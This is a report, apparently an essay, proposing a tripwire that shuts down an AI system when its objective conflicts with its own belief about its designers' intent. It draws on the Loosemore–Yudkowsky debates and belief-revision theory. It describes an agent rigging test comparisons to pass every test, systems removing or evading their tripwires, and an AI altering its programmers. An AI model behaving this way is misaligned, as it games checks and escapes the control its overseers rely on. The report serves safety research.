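# Detecting conflict between an AI system's objective and its knowledge of what its designers intended, as a trigger for shutdown

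## Where the idea comes from and what it proposes

The objective of an AI system is whatever its choices optimize, whether programmers wrote it into the code or the system learned it in training. The designers' intent is the result they expected when they chose that objective or the way of training it. The two can differ, because an objective has to be something a machine can compute and people are bad at writing down everything they want. A capable system also has a world model, which is its set of beliefs about the world, including people and itself. So a system can pursue an objective that conflicts with its designers' intent even though its world model contains the information that the two conflict. The proposal is to detect this situation automatically and stop the system before it does harm.

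The standard example is an AI whose designers tell it to maximize human happiness. In 2012 the writer Gary Marcus suggested in the *New Yorker* that a machine with such a goal might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, described a variant in which the machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Richard Loosemore (2014) quoted both and gave the case its name in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*.

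Here the objective is the amount of happiness, as the code measures it. Drugging everyone scores higher than any plan that leaves people to their jobs and marriages. The designers intended something like lives that people would be glad to lead. The system's world model, if it is accurate, predicts that people will fight the drip and that the designers will be appalled by it. The system then plans the drip even though it knows that nobody intended it.

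A tripwire is an automatic check that stops a running system when a set condition is met. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with suggesting that tripwires could monitor an advanced AI and shut it down if it appears to behave dangerously. In the happiness case, the condition would be narrower, and the tripwire would stop the system when its chosen plan departs too far from what it believes its designers wanted.

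### The dispute over the smiling faces

The idea came out of a long argument about whether the drip scenario makes sense, which began in 2006 between Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and the researcher Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky imagined a neural network that learns to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any person) whose objective is to produce whatever that network scores as a smile. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it looks well behaved. Once it can build things at the molecular scale, it can tile the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, each of which the network scores as a smile.

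Hibbard thought this scenario absurd. In the reply that Loosemore quotes, he complained that it needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but so unintelligent that it "cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face".

Yudkowsky replied in 2011 that even a million labelled pictures would not guarantee that the simplest rule fitting them all excludes every molecular smiley face an AI could engineer. If the rule did exclude them, the AI would fill the available matter with as many real smiling faces as would fit, which is no better. He also suggested why competent programmers resist this point. A system's code is what makes it act, but they picture a ghost in the machine, a separate agent that reads the code as instructions and corrects the programmer's mistakes.

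Hibbard and Yudkowsky were talking about different components. Hibbard's objection concerns the world model, and there it is surely correct, because a system able to rebuild the galaxy can tell a person from a dot. Yudkowsky's scenario concerns the classifier that defines the objective, which may stay as crude as it was when it was trained. A single system can contain both, in which case its world model and its classifier would classify the same tiny face differently. A tripwire would be designed to detect this disagreement, though neither man was proposing to build anything on it.

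By 2013 Loosemore had joined the debate on Hibbard's side. He argued that a machine too confused to distinguish maximizing pleasure from drugging everyone would be just as confused about everything else, including which end of a weapon to point at the enemy, and so could never become powerful. The later essay *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* credits Loosemore with the phrase in its title, which it dates to 2012 or earlier.

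Rob Bensinger replied with the slogan people now remember from the exchange, "the genie knows, but doesn't care." He granted Loosemore that a superintelligent AI may understand human wishes better than humans do, and may even work out that its programmers would wish they had written it differently if they knew what it was doing. But this knowledge gives the AI no reason to change course unless its objective already refers to those wishes. Nor can the programmers postpone the problem by telling the machine to become benevolent once it is clever enough to know what benevolence is. They would have to write that instruction into the first, unintelligent version of the system, in terms that version can follow, when they don't yet know how.

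This seems decisive against anyone who expects intelligence alone to produce good behaviour. It also contains a useful concession, since Bensinger and Loosemore agree that the system would know what its designers intended.

### The checking code

Loosemore set out his full case at a 2014 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He argued that Yudkowsky's ghost is unnecessary because an ordinary piece of software, a "checking code", could do its job by comparing the AI's motivation code with what the programmers said they intended.

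Loosemore's proposal changed a little as he rewrote the paper. In the July 2014 version, the checking code acts on "even the slightest hint of a discrepancy". In the 2015 version for the discussion forum LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, it compares what the AI plans to do with what the programmers are now saying they meant, and it has the final decision on any plan of action. The 2015 wording is much more practical, because comparing code with intent requires foreseeing everything the code might lead to, while comparing a plan with intent only requires looking at the plan, which can be done before each action.

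All the versions check against what the programmers say, whereas this kind of tripwire checks against what the system believes they meant. Programmers can only comment on plans they are shown and understand, but a world model can give some assessment of any plan the system can generate. The difficulty is that someone has to extract the belief from the system and be sure it is the right one.

Yudkowsky had considered a check of this sort and called it "an extremely good idea", but added that programmers can make mistakes in "do what I mean" code as in any other code, and that a system built to satisfy its programmers might do so more easily by altering them. Loosemore found this baffling, because an AI that must ask before it acts would have to ask before rewiring anyone's brain. In his view, the scenario only works if efficiency outranks the check, and designers are free to give efficiency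 a much lower priority.

Loosemore is right that a check that can veto a plan differs from a preference that the planner weighs against its other preferences, and Yudkowsky's example was of a preference. But he goes too far in claiming that a trivial reordering of priorities makes the whole problem disappear. Putting the check first determines what happens after it flags a plan, but doesn't affect whether it flags the right plans.

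Loosemore treated the checking code as a side point and called a claim about coherence the heart of his argument. Any AI as clever as its makers would know that its abstract concepts have imprecise boundaries, that its probabilities can be off, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that its searches stop early for lack of computing power, so its conclusions may depend on where they stop. It would therefore know that its reasoning can go wrong, and that a design error that sets it against its designers' intentions is a perfect example. Yet when the programmers point this out to the Maverick Nanny, it carries on as though its conclusion were beyond question. Loosemore named this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He did not believe that an intelligent system could act on the doctrine while knowing it to be false. He argued that a machine able to ignore so large an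 inconsistency would have been ignoring others since early in its development, and would never have become clever enough to threaten anyone.

From this, Loosemore drew the optimistic conclusion that such a machine would spot the flaw in its own design and ask for a new one. It would replace explicit goal statements and a single number to maximize with what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many weak constraints are balanced against one another so that no single one can dominate the result. He holds that human brains already work this way, so there are about seven billion existing examples of this design and none of the goal-maximizing kind. The machine would also put the checking code in the most secure place it could find.

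Loosemore's critics on LessWrong did not think the doctrine described their view. In the thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, the first commenter answered no. On this account, the Nanny understands the protests and updates its beliefs, so it learns that the programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. Its behaviour stays the same because that belief has almost nothing to do with what it is trying to achieve. One of the first commenters on Loosemore's 2015 essay made the same point with an example in which programmers write code to maximize benevolence as defined by a predicate B001, when they would really like B002. The machine may come to know this, but the commenter asked why a machine that maximizes B001 would rewrite itself to maximize B002.

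The critics have the stronger argument. Every item on Loosemore's list of fallibilities is a way for a *belief* to be wrong, and he needs the objective to be wrong in the same way. Unless a goal can in some sense contradict a belief about what the designers intended, a system's humility about its beliefs gives it no reason to question its goals. The next section discusses whether such a contradiction is possible.

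Later in the thread, a participant pointed out that Loosemore had described two doctrines under one name: one in which the machine does something foolish because it thinks it is right, and another in which it sees that the plan is foolish but is compelled to carry it out. Loosemore answered that he had meant something very close to the second. He also reported that Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* predicts that goal-driven systems will resist being turned off, had readily accepted that the doctrine was implicit in the systems Omohundro had in mind. If so, the two camps were describing the same machine but disagreed about whether anything like it could get far enough to be dangerous.

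### Three claims in one

Much of the heat in these exchanges comes from running together three claims, which need quite different evidence.

One assumption is that the system will notice the conflict. Both camps more or less assume this of a very capable system, but a system may hold the relevant facts without having compared them. A commenter on the 2015 essay described the task in engineering terms, as building a box that takes in source code, a goal statement and a world model, and outputs a warning exactly when the goal statement is inconsistent with the world model. The box must contain code that compares the two. The commenter thought this was possible and wanted to know how to do it. An ordinary planner doesn't need this comparison, because it uses the world model to predict what a plan will achieve without checking whether anybody wanted that result. It could therefore hold accurate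 information that nobody intended the drip and never use it.

Another claim, Loosemore's conclusion and the weakest of the three, is that the system will correct itself once it notices the conflict. As a participant in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* observes, a system that rewrites a goal because the goal is false must already have a higher-priority goal of truth. Designers might build in that goal, but it does not follow from intelligence alone. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar argument to Loosemore's in her opening statement at the Munk debate on AI risk. She discussed an AI that is asked to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans because they are the source of the emissions. She called this example a case of the fallacy of dumb superintelligence, since a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand why they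 had made the request. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* repeats Bensinger's reply from a decade earlier, that understanding a request does not make a system want to fulfil it.

The remaining claim, and the subject of this report, is that engineers could make the system stop when it notices the conflict. The original dispute gave this idea only a few lines. While defending his essay, Loosemore imagined a gardening AI with the goal of picking strawberries, whose planner concludes with certainty that it should use a flamethrower. The AI knows what strawberries are for, can predict that smears of charcoal will arrive in the kitchen, and can hear the people there protesting. Loosemore remarked that one option was for it to go into a safe mode, but he then asked readers to suppose it had none and returned to arguing about coherence. Another participant credited him with a simple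 suggestion that MIRI seemed never to have considered, which was that an AI could lapse into a "safety mode" when it met a contradiction, if its designers had built it that way.

The proposal differs from self-correction in that designers must build the system to stop when its objective conflicts with what it knows they intended. The slogan about the genie not caring is no objection, because the system can be indifferent to its designers' wishes as long as it represents them and another part of the machine acts on the mismatch. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* similarly remarks that a safety feature is pointless unless it overrides the machine's ostensible purpose, and that even an off switch works this way.

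Bensinger's other argument still applies, since people have to write the tripwire before they can rely on the system's intelligence. But the tripwire's task is simpler. An AI that must do what its designers mean has to act on its interpretation of their wishes in every situation it meets, so a misinterpretation leads to a wrong action. A tripwire only has to recognize that a plan is probably unwanted, without working out what to do instead. If it errs, it either stops a harmless system or fails to stop a harmful one that would have kept running without it anyway.

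Language models learn most of what they know about human wishes from text, before anyone trains them to be helpful. This order is more favourable than the early disputants feared. They assumed that an AI might go from weak to unstoppable too fast for anyone to intervene, so its goals had to be fixed before it knew anything. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* argues that deep neural networks learn at a fairly predictable pace, at least below human level, and that developers can pause training once a network has a serviceable understanding of what people want, then direct its motivations toward that. The essay proposes using this understanding to give the AI better goals, with the caveat that such goals might not survive further learning. A tripwire would use the same understanding only to compare it with the AI's objective.

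### The four parts of the tripwire

Any tripwire of this kind must measure both the system's objective and what the system believes its designers intended, compare the two, and trigger a response if they differ by more than a threshold.

A system's objective is easy to read when it is written in code, but hard to read when it comes from training, because no line of code states it. The best available substitute is often the system's plan. If the happiness machine ranks the drip above every alternative, that ranking is more reliable evidence of what it optimizes than the name its programmers gave the function.

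The AI's belief about what its designers intended has to come from its world model, independently of its objective. A commenter in the 2015 discussion illustrated the problem with an AI that inspects its own source code and finds that it maximizes a function called "programmersSatisfied". Loosemore would expect the AI to see that maximizing this function will not satisfy the programmers. But it could just as well conclude from the name that the programmers had told it exactly what satisfies them. Its objective and its belief about their intent would then agree, so the check would not trigger a shutdown even as the AI prepared the drip.

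The proposal also has to be read as a check against the designers' intent in particular. Loosemore often wrote as though a bad plan were bad because it contradicted everything the AI knows about the topic. A critic asked what would stop such an AI from deciding that immortality contradicts everything it knows about death, and refusing to help with ageing. The AI should instead check whether the people who set the task would accept the plan if they understood it. The dopamine drip fails this test, but a cure for ageing may well pass, since many designers would be delighted with it even though it would break with all past experience.

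The comparison needs a threshold because the two readings will almost never match exactly. Designers do not foresee most of what a capable system comes up with, and some of those unforeseen results are the reason for building it. Loosemore's "slightest hint of a discrepancy" amounts to a threshold close to zero. One of his critics predicted that an AI that must honour every contextual constraint at once would do nothing useful, because no plan satisfies them all.

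The simplest response to a detected conflict is to shut the system down completely. A safe mode might do less, such as holding the plan and calling a person. In either case, the objective must not influence whether the response happens. If the planner can treat stopping as one more drawback to weigh against a galaxy of happiness, it will accept the drawback or find a way around it. Babcock and colleagues warn that an AI with full control of its own hardware might remove its tripwires, and they recommend internal security boundaries that keep it from disabling them or learning what they are. Stopping the system doesn't change its objective, so if the designers restart the happiness machine without changing anything, it will draw up the same plan again.

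## When a goal and a belief about intent conflict

Suppose engineers give the happiness machine a consistency check, a program that searches the machine's beliefs for contradictions. Two of its beliefs are "I maximize G", where G is the happiness score in the code, and "my designers meant V", where V is the kind of life they hoped people would lead. The check finds no contradiction between them, because both are true and true statements cannot contradict each other. There would be a contradiction only if the machine also believed something false, such as that its designers meant G.

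A critic in the 2015 discussion compared this to people's relationship with evolution. People can work out what natural selection shaped them to do and still happily do something else. They use contraception, for example, and people don't generally consider that a logical error.

Loosemore thought there was clearly a contradiction, because the machine would have overwhelming evidence that the drip does not make people happy. They would scream, beg it to stop, and explain that there is more to happiness than dopamine. This is evidence that the drip doesn't provide what people mean by happiness, but the plan depends instead on the claim that the drip raises G, which may be true even if people protest beforehand.

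A commenter on the essay accused Loosemore of equivocating on the word "benevolence". Loosemore finds it absurd that a superintelligent machine could believe benevolence might involve forcing people to do something violently against their will. If "benevolence" means the quantity defined in the code, the belief may be correct. If it has its ordinary meaning, nothing in the machine's behaviour shows that it holds the belief. Loosemore called the comment rude and incoherent, and declined to spend time on it. He had already told an earlier commenter that he meant the word in its ordinary sense, and that the discrepancy between the two senses was the whole subject of his paper. That explanation is fair, but two concepts can differ without the machine holding contradictory beliefs.

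A participant in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* suggested that Loosemore's real target was "goal infallibility". Suppose a machine is programmed to make human brain chemistry resemble a recorded sample as closely as possible. It may accept advice on how to do this and recognize that its knowledge of chemistry is unreliable. But no argument about true happiness can show that it has misread its goal, because its goal is to match the sample.

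### Does the knowledge do anything?

The happiness machine would predict that its designers will try to unplug it, because it knows what they wanted. This knowledge affects which steps the machine takes toward G, but it doesn't count as a reason against pursuing G. Another critic slightly overstated the point by describing what the machine knows about human purposes as inert facts, with no caring attached by default.

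This predictive use gives the machine a reason to keep its picture of human wishes accurate. *Learning values versus learning knowledge*, a 2016 post, illustrates this with an AI that has to create chocolate bars from an incomplete definition. The post predicts that the AI will end up with two concepts. One will be loose enough to make the task trivial, so that any collection of more than one atom counts as a chocolate bar. The other, called "Schocolate bar", will pick out real chocolate bars, since it is still useful to know what people mean. The post relates this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

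Loosemore's side replied that the post had built the failure into its example. They argued that all definitions are incomplete and that people mostly cope with this without exploiting every gap. It does seem doubtful that every AI would deliberately loosen its definitions, but a tripwire needs only the other half of the prediction, that a concept learned for the sake of accuracy can stay accurate while the one in the objective is wrong. The tripwire would compare the machine's accurate concept, "Schocolate bar", with what the machine is about to make. By the post's logic, designers should not reward the machine for plans that pass this comparison, because that would make the accurate concept a target for optimization too.

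### Walled-off goals

A commenter on the same post objected that a machine could ignore such knowledge only if its designers had separated its goal system from the rest of what it knows. The commenter compared this to building a car whose wheels fall off when the driver presses a button on the dashboard, which is possible but takes extra work that nobody has a reason to do. On this view, an AI that understands "happiness" in conversation but misunderstands it in its own goals is engaged in a kind of doublethink, which must come from its design.

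Another participant answered that something has to make the AI use its knowledge when it pursues its goal, and that nobody had proposed how to do this. Even an AI that understood English perfectly, the participant argued, would need code in another language to make it follow English instructions. The commenter replied that in some designs the goal automatically draws on whatever the system has learned, just as a fan whirs without being shown how.

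Each side is right about some designs. In an ordinary planner with a handwritten scoring function, learning changes the predictions of what each plan will lead to but leaves the scoring function as it was. The car comparison fails for this design because the two parts start as separate programs, and leaving them unconnected takes programmers the least work.

In a unified design, the goal is to bring about whatever the system's world model classifies as happiness, so the goal improves as the system learns more about people. Such a system rates the drip poorly and probably never proposes it, so the commenter is right that this particular disaster requires the goal to be separate from the world model.

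But understanding happiness is different from knowing what the designers wanted. The unified machine might make people happy by lying to them about their careers and marriages. They would be happy in the full human sense, the designers would be appalled, and the machine could know both facts and still keep its goal. To prevent this, someone would have to connect the goal to the designers' intent in particular, which again raises the question of what the connecting code should be.

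Trained neural networks complicate the argument further, since they may have no separate goal component to isolate. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* warns that saying such a network must still be maximizing some G can be an empty claim, because all behaviour can be modelled as maximizing expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). A description of G is informative only if it predicts choices the system has not yet made. This is another reason to base a tripwire on the system's actual ranking of plans.

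Keeping a system's beliefs about intent separate from its objective also has an advantage. One of the 2015 commenters imagined an AI with a bug in its hard-coded arithmetic. The AI would never discover the bug, because it would check every sum with the same faulty code. A check on an objective has the same weakness if its only information about what the designers wanted comes from that objective. In the happiness machine, the separate world model makes the drip plan possible, but it also provides an independent belief about what the designers wanted, which could expose the plan. Experiments are needed to determine whether real language models hold such a belief separately from what they pursue.

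### Adding the correctness assumption

What turns the mismatch into a contradiction is one further statement, the correctness assumption, which says that the objective correctly expresses the designers' intent. It allows a short derivation:

1. If the objective is correct, the designers would accept the plan it ranks highest, provided they understood it.
2. The designers would not accept that plan if they understood it.
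3. Therefore the objective is not correct.

The argument is valid and doesn't depend on what the machine cares about. Its conclusion is about a piece of code, so an indifferent machine can reach it as easily as a benevolent one. If the machine also holds the correctness assumption, it believes both that its objective is correct and that it isn't, a contradiction the consistency check can detect. A real system must then decide which belief to retract, which is the subject of belief revision.

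Loosemore would have said that the machine already holds the assumption. In the 2015 discussion, he argued that an AI hardwired to carry out its planner's conclusions implicitly believes that the planner is always right, because it acts as though it did. But a planner can pursue G without any view on whether G was a good choice, just as a thermostat set to 30 degrees heats the house to 30 degrees without believing that the household wants it that hot.

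So the designers have to add the assumption, which is natural because they presumably believe it when they switch the system on. Once they have written it down as a belief, evidence can count against it, which is not true of a bare instruction to maximize G.

The idea that an AI's goal can fail to match what its designers wanted predates this dispute. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, argued that a well-designed AI should be sensitive to its programmers' intent and not blindly follow "a definition that has outlived the intent of the programmers". He was describing how such an AI should choose its actions, whereas the derivation only requires the system to conclude that something is wrong with its objective.

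### Where the premises can fail

The first premise is true only if "correct" means that the objective ranks an acceptable plan highest whenever one is available. Being usually right is not enough, because an objective can match the designers' judgment of every ordinary plan and still give its highest score to a terrible one, as the smile classifier did.

Even then, the planner may not have found an acceptable plan, because real searches stop early, as Loosemore pointed out. Suppose it has found three plans, all bad, when time runs out. Even with a correct objective, it will choose the least bad one, and the designers will reject it. The search caused the failure, but the derivation would lead to the false conclusion that the objective is wrong.

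Comparing plans the planner has already found can fix this. If one of them is a plan the designers would accept, and the objective ranks an unacceptable plan above it, the problem is the objective's ranking rather than a short search.

Mistaken predictions cause a different problem. A medical AI might recommend a drug that causes strokes because it wrongly predicts that the drug will cure depression. The designers would reject the plan if they knew its real effects, even though the objective may be exactly what they wanted. The check should therefore test whether the designers would accept the results that the planner predicts. The same mistaken prediction then affects both sides of the comparison, so any remaining disagreement must have another cause. Such a check will still approve the drug, because it tests only the objective and doesn't detect errors in the world model.

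The second premise is a claim about people, and the system can only estimate whether it is true. The designers must understand the plan, which rules out approval the system could get with a misleading summary and objections based on a misunderstanding.

The question also has to be about the designers as they are before the plan affects them. Once the drip is running, everyone may be delighted with it, and the programmers whose brains Yudkowsky's AI rewires would also approve. Using the designers' judgment from before the plan takes effect makes Loosemore's objection, that the AI would have to ask first, part of the definition.

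Since the second premise is uncertain, it should be a probability. The acceptance estimate a(p) is the system's own probability that its designers, as they are now, would accept plan p if they understood it. The derivation then has a probabilistic version. Let C be the correctness assumption, and let r be the probability that the designers would accept the selected plan p if C were true. The probability that C is true and the designers accept p is r × P(C), which cannot exceed the probability that they accept p at all. Therefore:

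P(C) ≤ a(p) / r

If the first premise is reliable, r is close to 1, and a very low acceptance estimate means the objective is almost certainly wrong. If the planner may not have found anything acceptable, r is low too, and the formula rules out very little.

### The conflict score

In a hypothetical example, the designers of a coding agent (an AI that writes and edits software) want a working program. The agent's objective is the percentage of automated tests that the program passes, and each test compares the program's output with the right answer. The agent can repair the program, which will get it through 60% of the tests in the time available, or rig the comparison so that any output counts as correct, which will get it through all of them.

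| Plan | Tests passed | Acceptance estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repair the program honestly | 60% | 0.90 |
| Rig the test comparison | 100% | 0.02 |

The rigged comparison scores highest on the objective. The agent's world model assigns this plan a 2% chance of being acceptable, perhaps because some designers might be testing whether the comparison can be rigged. The model assigns the honest plan a 90% chance, since most designers would accept a partial repair even if they had hoped for more.

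The conflict score is the acceptance estimate of the most acceptable available plan minus that of the plan the objective selects:

conflict score = 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88

The score is zero when the plan chosen under the objective is the most acceptable one, or ties with it. The score is near 1 when the designers would almost certainly reject the chosen plan and almost certainly accept another that was available.

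In the example, there is at least a 90% chance that the agent has found an acceptable plan, because the honest repair alone has a 90% chance of being acceptable. If it has found one, a correct objective would rank an acceptable plan first. So r is at least 0.90, assuming that the designers' opinion of the honest repair doesn't depend on whether the objective is correct. The probability that the objective is correct is therefore at most 0.02 / 0.90, or about 2%.

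A plan can have a low acceptance estimate because the task has no good options, so a low estimate alone is not a good reason to stop the agent. Suppose the agent has to repair a damaged customer database that has no backup, and every method loses some records. The most acceptable repair has an estimate of 0.30, and the repair that best meets the agent's objective has an estimate of 0.25. A rule that stops any plan below 0.50 would stop the agent, although its plan is almost as acceptable as the best one available. The conflict score is only 0.05, because the difficulty is in the task and not in the objective.

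When both acceptance estimates are tiny, their difference is a better score than their ratio, though a ratio might seem more principled because the formula for P(C) uses one. Estimates of 0.01 and 0.001 have the same ratio as 0.90 and 0.09, but a system's guesses about people are probably not accurate enough for the first pair to mean much. Subtraction gives the first pair a score close to zero.

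The difference also has weaknesses. If every plan on the list is unacceptable, the score will be close to zero, so designers would probably want a separate minimum for the acceptance estimate in dangerous settings. The score also depends on which plans count as available. If the list always includes "do nothing and ask", with an estimate of 0.95, the database repair scores 0.70 instead of 0.05, and the score becomes a test for low acceptance again. To avoid this, the comparison should cover only plans that attempt the task, and asking should remain a possible response to a high score.

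### Ignorance, uncertainty and disagreement

A bad plan does not always involve a conflict in this sense. A coding agent might never have learned that people object to rigged tests. It would then give both plans an estimate of 0.90, so its score would be zero. Its objective would be just as far from what the designers wanted as before, and the damage would be the same. But nothing the agent knows would conflict with its objective, so the check would have nothing to detect. Lowering the threshold would not fix this, though better training might.

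A system can also be unsure what its designers meant. If they ask it to "clean up" a program, they may want the program to run faster or to be easier to read. The system might give the two plans estimates of 0.55 and 0.45, so the score is 0.10 at most. It may well pick the wrong plan, but it doesn't know which one is wrong. Asking the designers a single question would probably tell it which they meant.

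*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* gives an example that distinguishes uncertainty from conflict. An AI programmed to do whatever its programmers say will make humans happy may be unsure what they meant, and they can convince it that it misunderstood them. This doubt is part of pursuing its objective. But nobody can convince it that it should listen to all of humanity instead of them, even if the programmers had intended that all along. If it knew they had, its objective would conflict with its knowledge, and following its instructions more carefully would not resolve the conflict.

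Disagreement among the designers is harder to handle, because a(p) treats them as if they shared one opinion. Suppose seven of ten designers would accept a plan and three would refuse it. Even if the system is certain of this, it can't estimate acceptance until someone decides whose acceptance counts. The value of a(p) is close to 1 if a majority is enough and close to 0 if all ten must agree. If the list also includes a plan that all ten would accept, the conflict score is near 0 under the majority rule and near 1 under the unanimity rule.

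Some disagreements disappear once the designers understand the plan. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two factions of politicians fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A system that knew the accident figures could predict what each faction would accept if that faction knew them too.

Other disagreements would remain no matter how much information the designers had. One participant in the 2015 discussion knew people who think that directly stimulating the brain's pleasure centres is the right way to live, and would do it to themselves if they could. If one of them were on the design team, no fact about dopamine would settle whether the team accepts a voluntary version of the drip. The designers would have to choose a rule for such cases before switching the system on.

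## Belief revision and truth maintenance

Suppose the designers of the coding agent write the correctness assumption into its beliefs. The agent now believes that its objective is correct, that rigging the test comparison scores highest on that objective, and that its designers would reject a rigged comparison. These beliefs cannot all be true. The agent can restore consistency by dropping any one of them, but only dropping the first implies that the objective is wrong. Logicians and computer scientists have studied such choices since the 1970s, and a tripwire can use many of their methods, but logic alone does not determine which belief to drop.

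### The AGM theory

The standard theory of belief change, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and comes from their 1985 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes it as still the core of the field. AGM models an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences K that contains everything that follows logically from its members. This is written K = Cn(K), where Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what the agent is committed to believing.

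An agent can change K in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences to stop p from following from the rest. Revision, written K * p, adds p and removes whatever is needed to keep the beliefs consistent. The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

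The agent first stops believing that p is false (¬p means "not p"), and then adds p. AGM requires revision to satisfy six basic postulates:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing beyond the new sentence and what follows from it and the old beliefs. |
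| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If the new sentence contradicts nothing, the agent gives nothing up. |
| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | Only a self-contradictory input can make the result inconsistent. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | Rewording a sentence makes no difference. |

In the coding agent's case, let C be the assumption that the objective is correct, B the belief that the rigged comparison scores best, and R the belief that the designers would reject it. Given that the designers would accept the honest repair, C and B imply, by the definition of a correct objective, that they would also accept the rigged comparison, which contradicts R.

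When the agent revises its beliefs by R, Success requires it to keep R, and Consistency requires it to drop C, B, or both. The postulates don't specify which. They even allow an agent to respond to every contradiction by forgetting everything except the new sentence and its consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

The success postulate also makes the outcome depend on which belief the agent acquires last. Suppose the agent already believes B and R, and a designer then types that the objective is correct. The agent has to accept this, so it must give up B or R, and it may conclude that its designers would be happy with a rigged comparison. Routine reassurance should not have that effect. Some later theories drop the postulate. In semi-revision, for example, an agent accepts a new sentence only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts.

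The Levi identity creates another problem because the agent removes the conflicting belief before it adds the new one. The agent therefore never holds contradictory beliefs, and a tripwire triggered by a contradiction would never fire. The steps can run in the opposite order only if the agent keeps a belief base, a list of the beliefs it holds in their own right, without all their consequences. The agent can then add R, find the contradiction, and decide what to remove. The tripwire should run after the agent adds R and before it removes anything.

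A belief base also avoids the most disputed AGM postulate for contraction. Recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, requires that an agent who gives up p and then accepts it again gets all the old beliefs back. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a reader believes from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book was a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source then reports that she had a child, the reader has no reason to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. Similarly, the coding agent might give up C when it stops believing that its designers would accept a certain plan. Under Recovery, learning that they do accept the plan would bring C back, although approval of one plan is weak evidence that the objective is right about all the others.

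### Entrenchment

AGM chooses between the permitted revisions using entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how much the agent should resist giving them up. The ranking has to be transitive. If p implies q, then p is at most as entrenched as q, because the agent cannot give up q and keep p. A conjunction is as entrenched as its less entrenched part. Sentences the agent doesn't believe rank lowest, and only logical truths can rank highest.

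An agent that has to give up "C and B" drops whichever ranks lower, or both if they rank equally. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that giving up beliefs according to such a ranking is equivalent to satisfying the six basic postulates plus two more about conjunctions. An agent that satisfies all eight therefore behaves as if it had a ranking, even if no one wrote one down.

Gärdenfors thought that beliefs with a lot of explanatory power should be among the last an agent gives up, so when a law of nature conflicts with a single factual claim, the agent should generally keep the law. This is sensible in science but gives the wrong answer for the tripwire. The correctness assumption C resembles a law, since it supports a prediction about every plan the agent will ever consider, while R concerns only one plan. An agent that followed Gärdenfors's advice would keep C and decide that its designers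 don't mind rigged tests.

Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, argued that the reasons for keeping beliefs are economic, not logical, because beliefs are useful and take effort to acquire. He therefore treated revision as the agent choosing among possible sets of beliefs according to its preferences, which can favour ignorance. Doyle's example is Winston Smith in *1984*, who is better off not knowing certain facts because he will be tortured if he reveals them.

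This account is probably right about people, and it shows what designers have to prevent. If the coding agent's objective determined which beliefs it preferred to keep, the agent would have a reason to drop R, because doing so would remove an obstacle to a perfect test score. The ranking of beliefs must therefore come from something other than the objective.

Doyle listed standards a designer might use, including how specific a belief is, how recent, how long-standing, how probable, and how much authority its source has. He also proved that no method of combining such partial rankings meets every reasonable condition. In the coding agent, long standing and authority favour C, which the designers installed on the first day, while recency and specificity favour R, so somebody has to decide which standards matter.

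### Doyle's truth maintenance system

AGM describes what an agent should believe after a change, but a program also needs a way to find the beliefs responsible for a contradiction. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979, before AGM existed, provides one. It works alongside a separate problem solver. *An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that the problem solver draws the inferences and the truth maintenance system records them.

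Doyle's system has a node for each possible belief and labels it IN if the system currently accepts the belief and OUT if it does not. OUT does not mean false, since a belief and its negation can both be OUT. A justification records which nodes support another node. It can also require certain nodes to be OUT, which lets the system represent assumptions as beliefs it accepts as long as nothing shows otherwise. Some nodes stand for contradictions, and the system has to act whenever one of them becomes IN.

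The coding agent's case would run as follows:

1. When the agent starts up, C is IN because nothing indicates that the objective is wrong.
2. The planner scores the available plans, and B comes IN on the assumption that it scored them properly.
3. The problem solver infers from C and B that the designers would accept the rigged comparison. The truth maintenance system stores the justification.
4. The world model supplies R, on the assumption that it has judged the designers correctly. The contradiction node comes IN.
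5. The system traces the contradiction back through the stored justifications until it reaches the assumptions behind it.
6. It records that these assumptions cannot all hold, selects one as the culprit, and makes it OUT.
7. Every belief that depended on the culprit also goes OUT, unless it has another justification.

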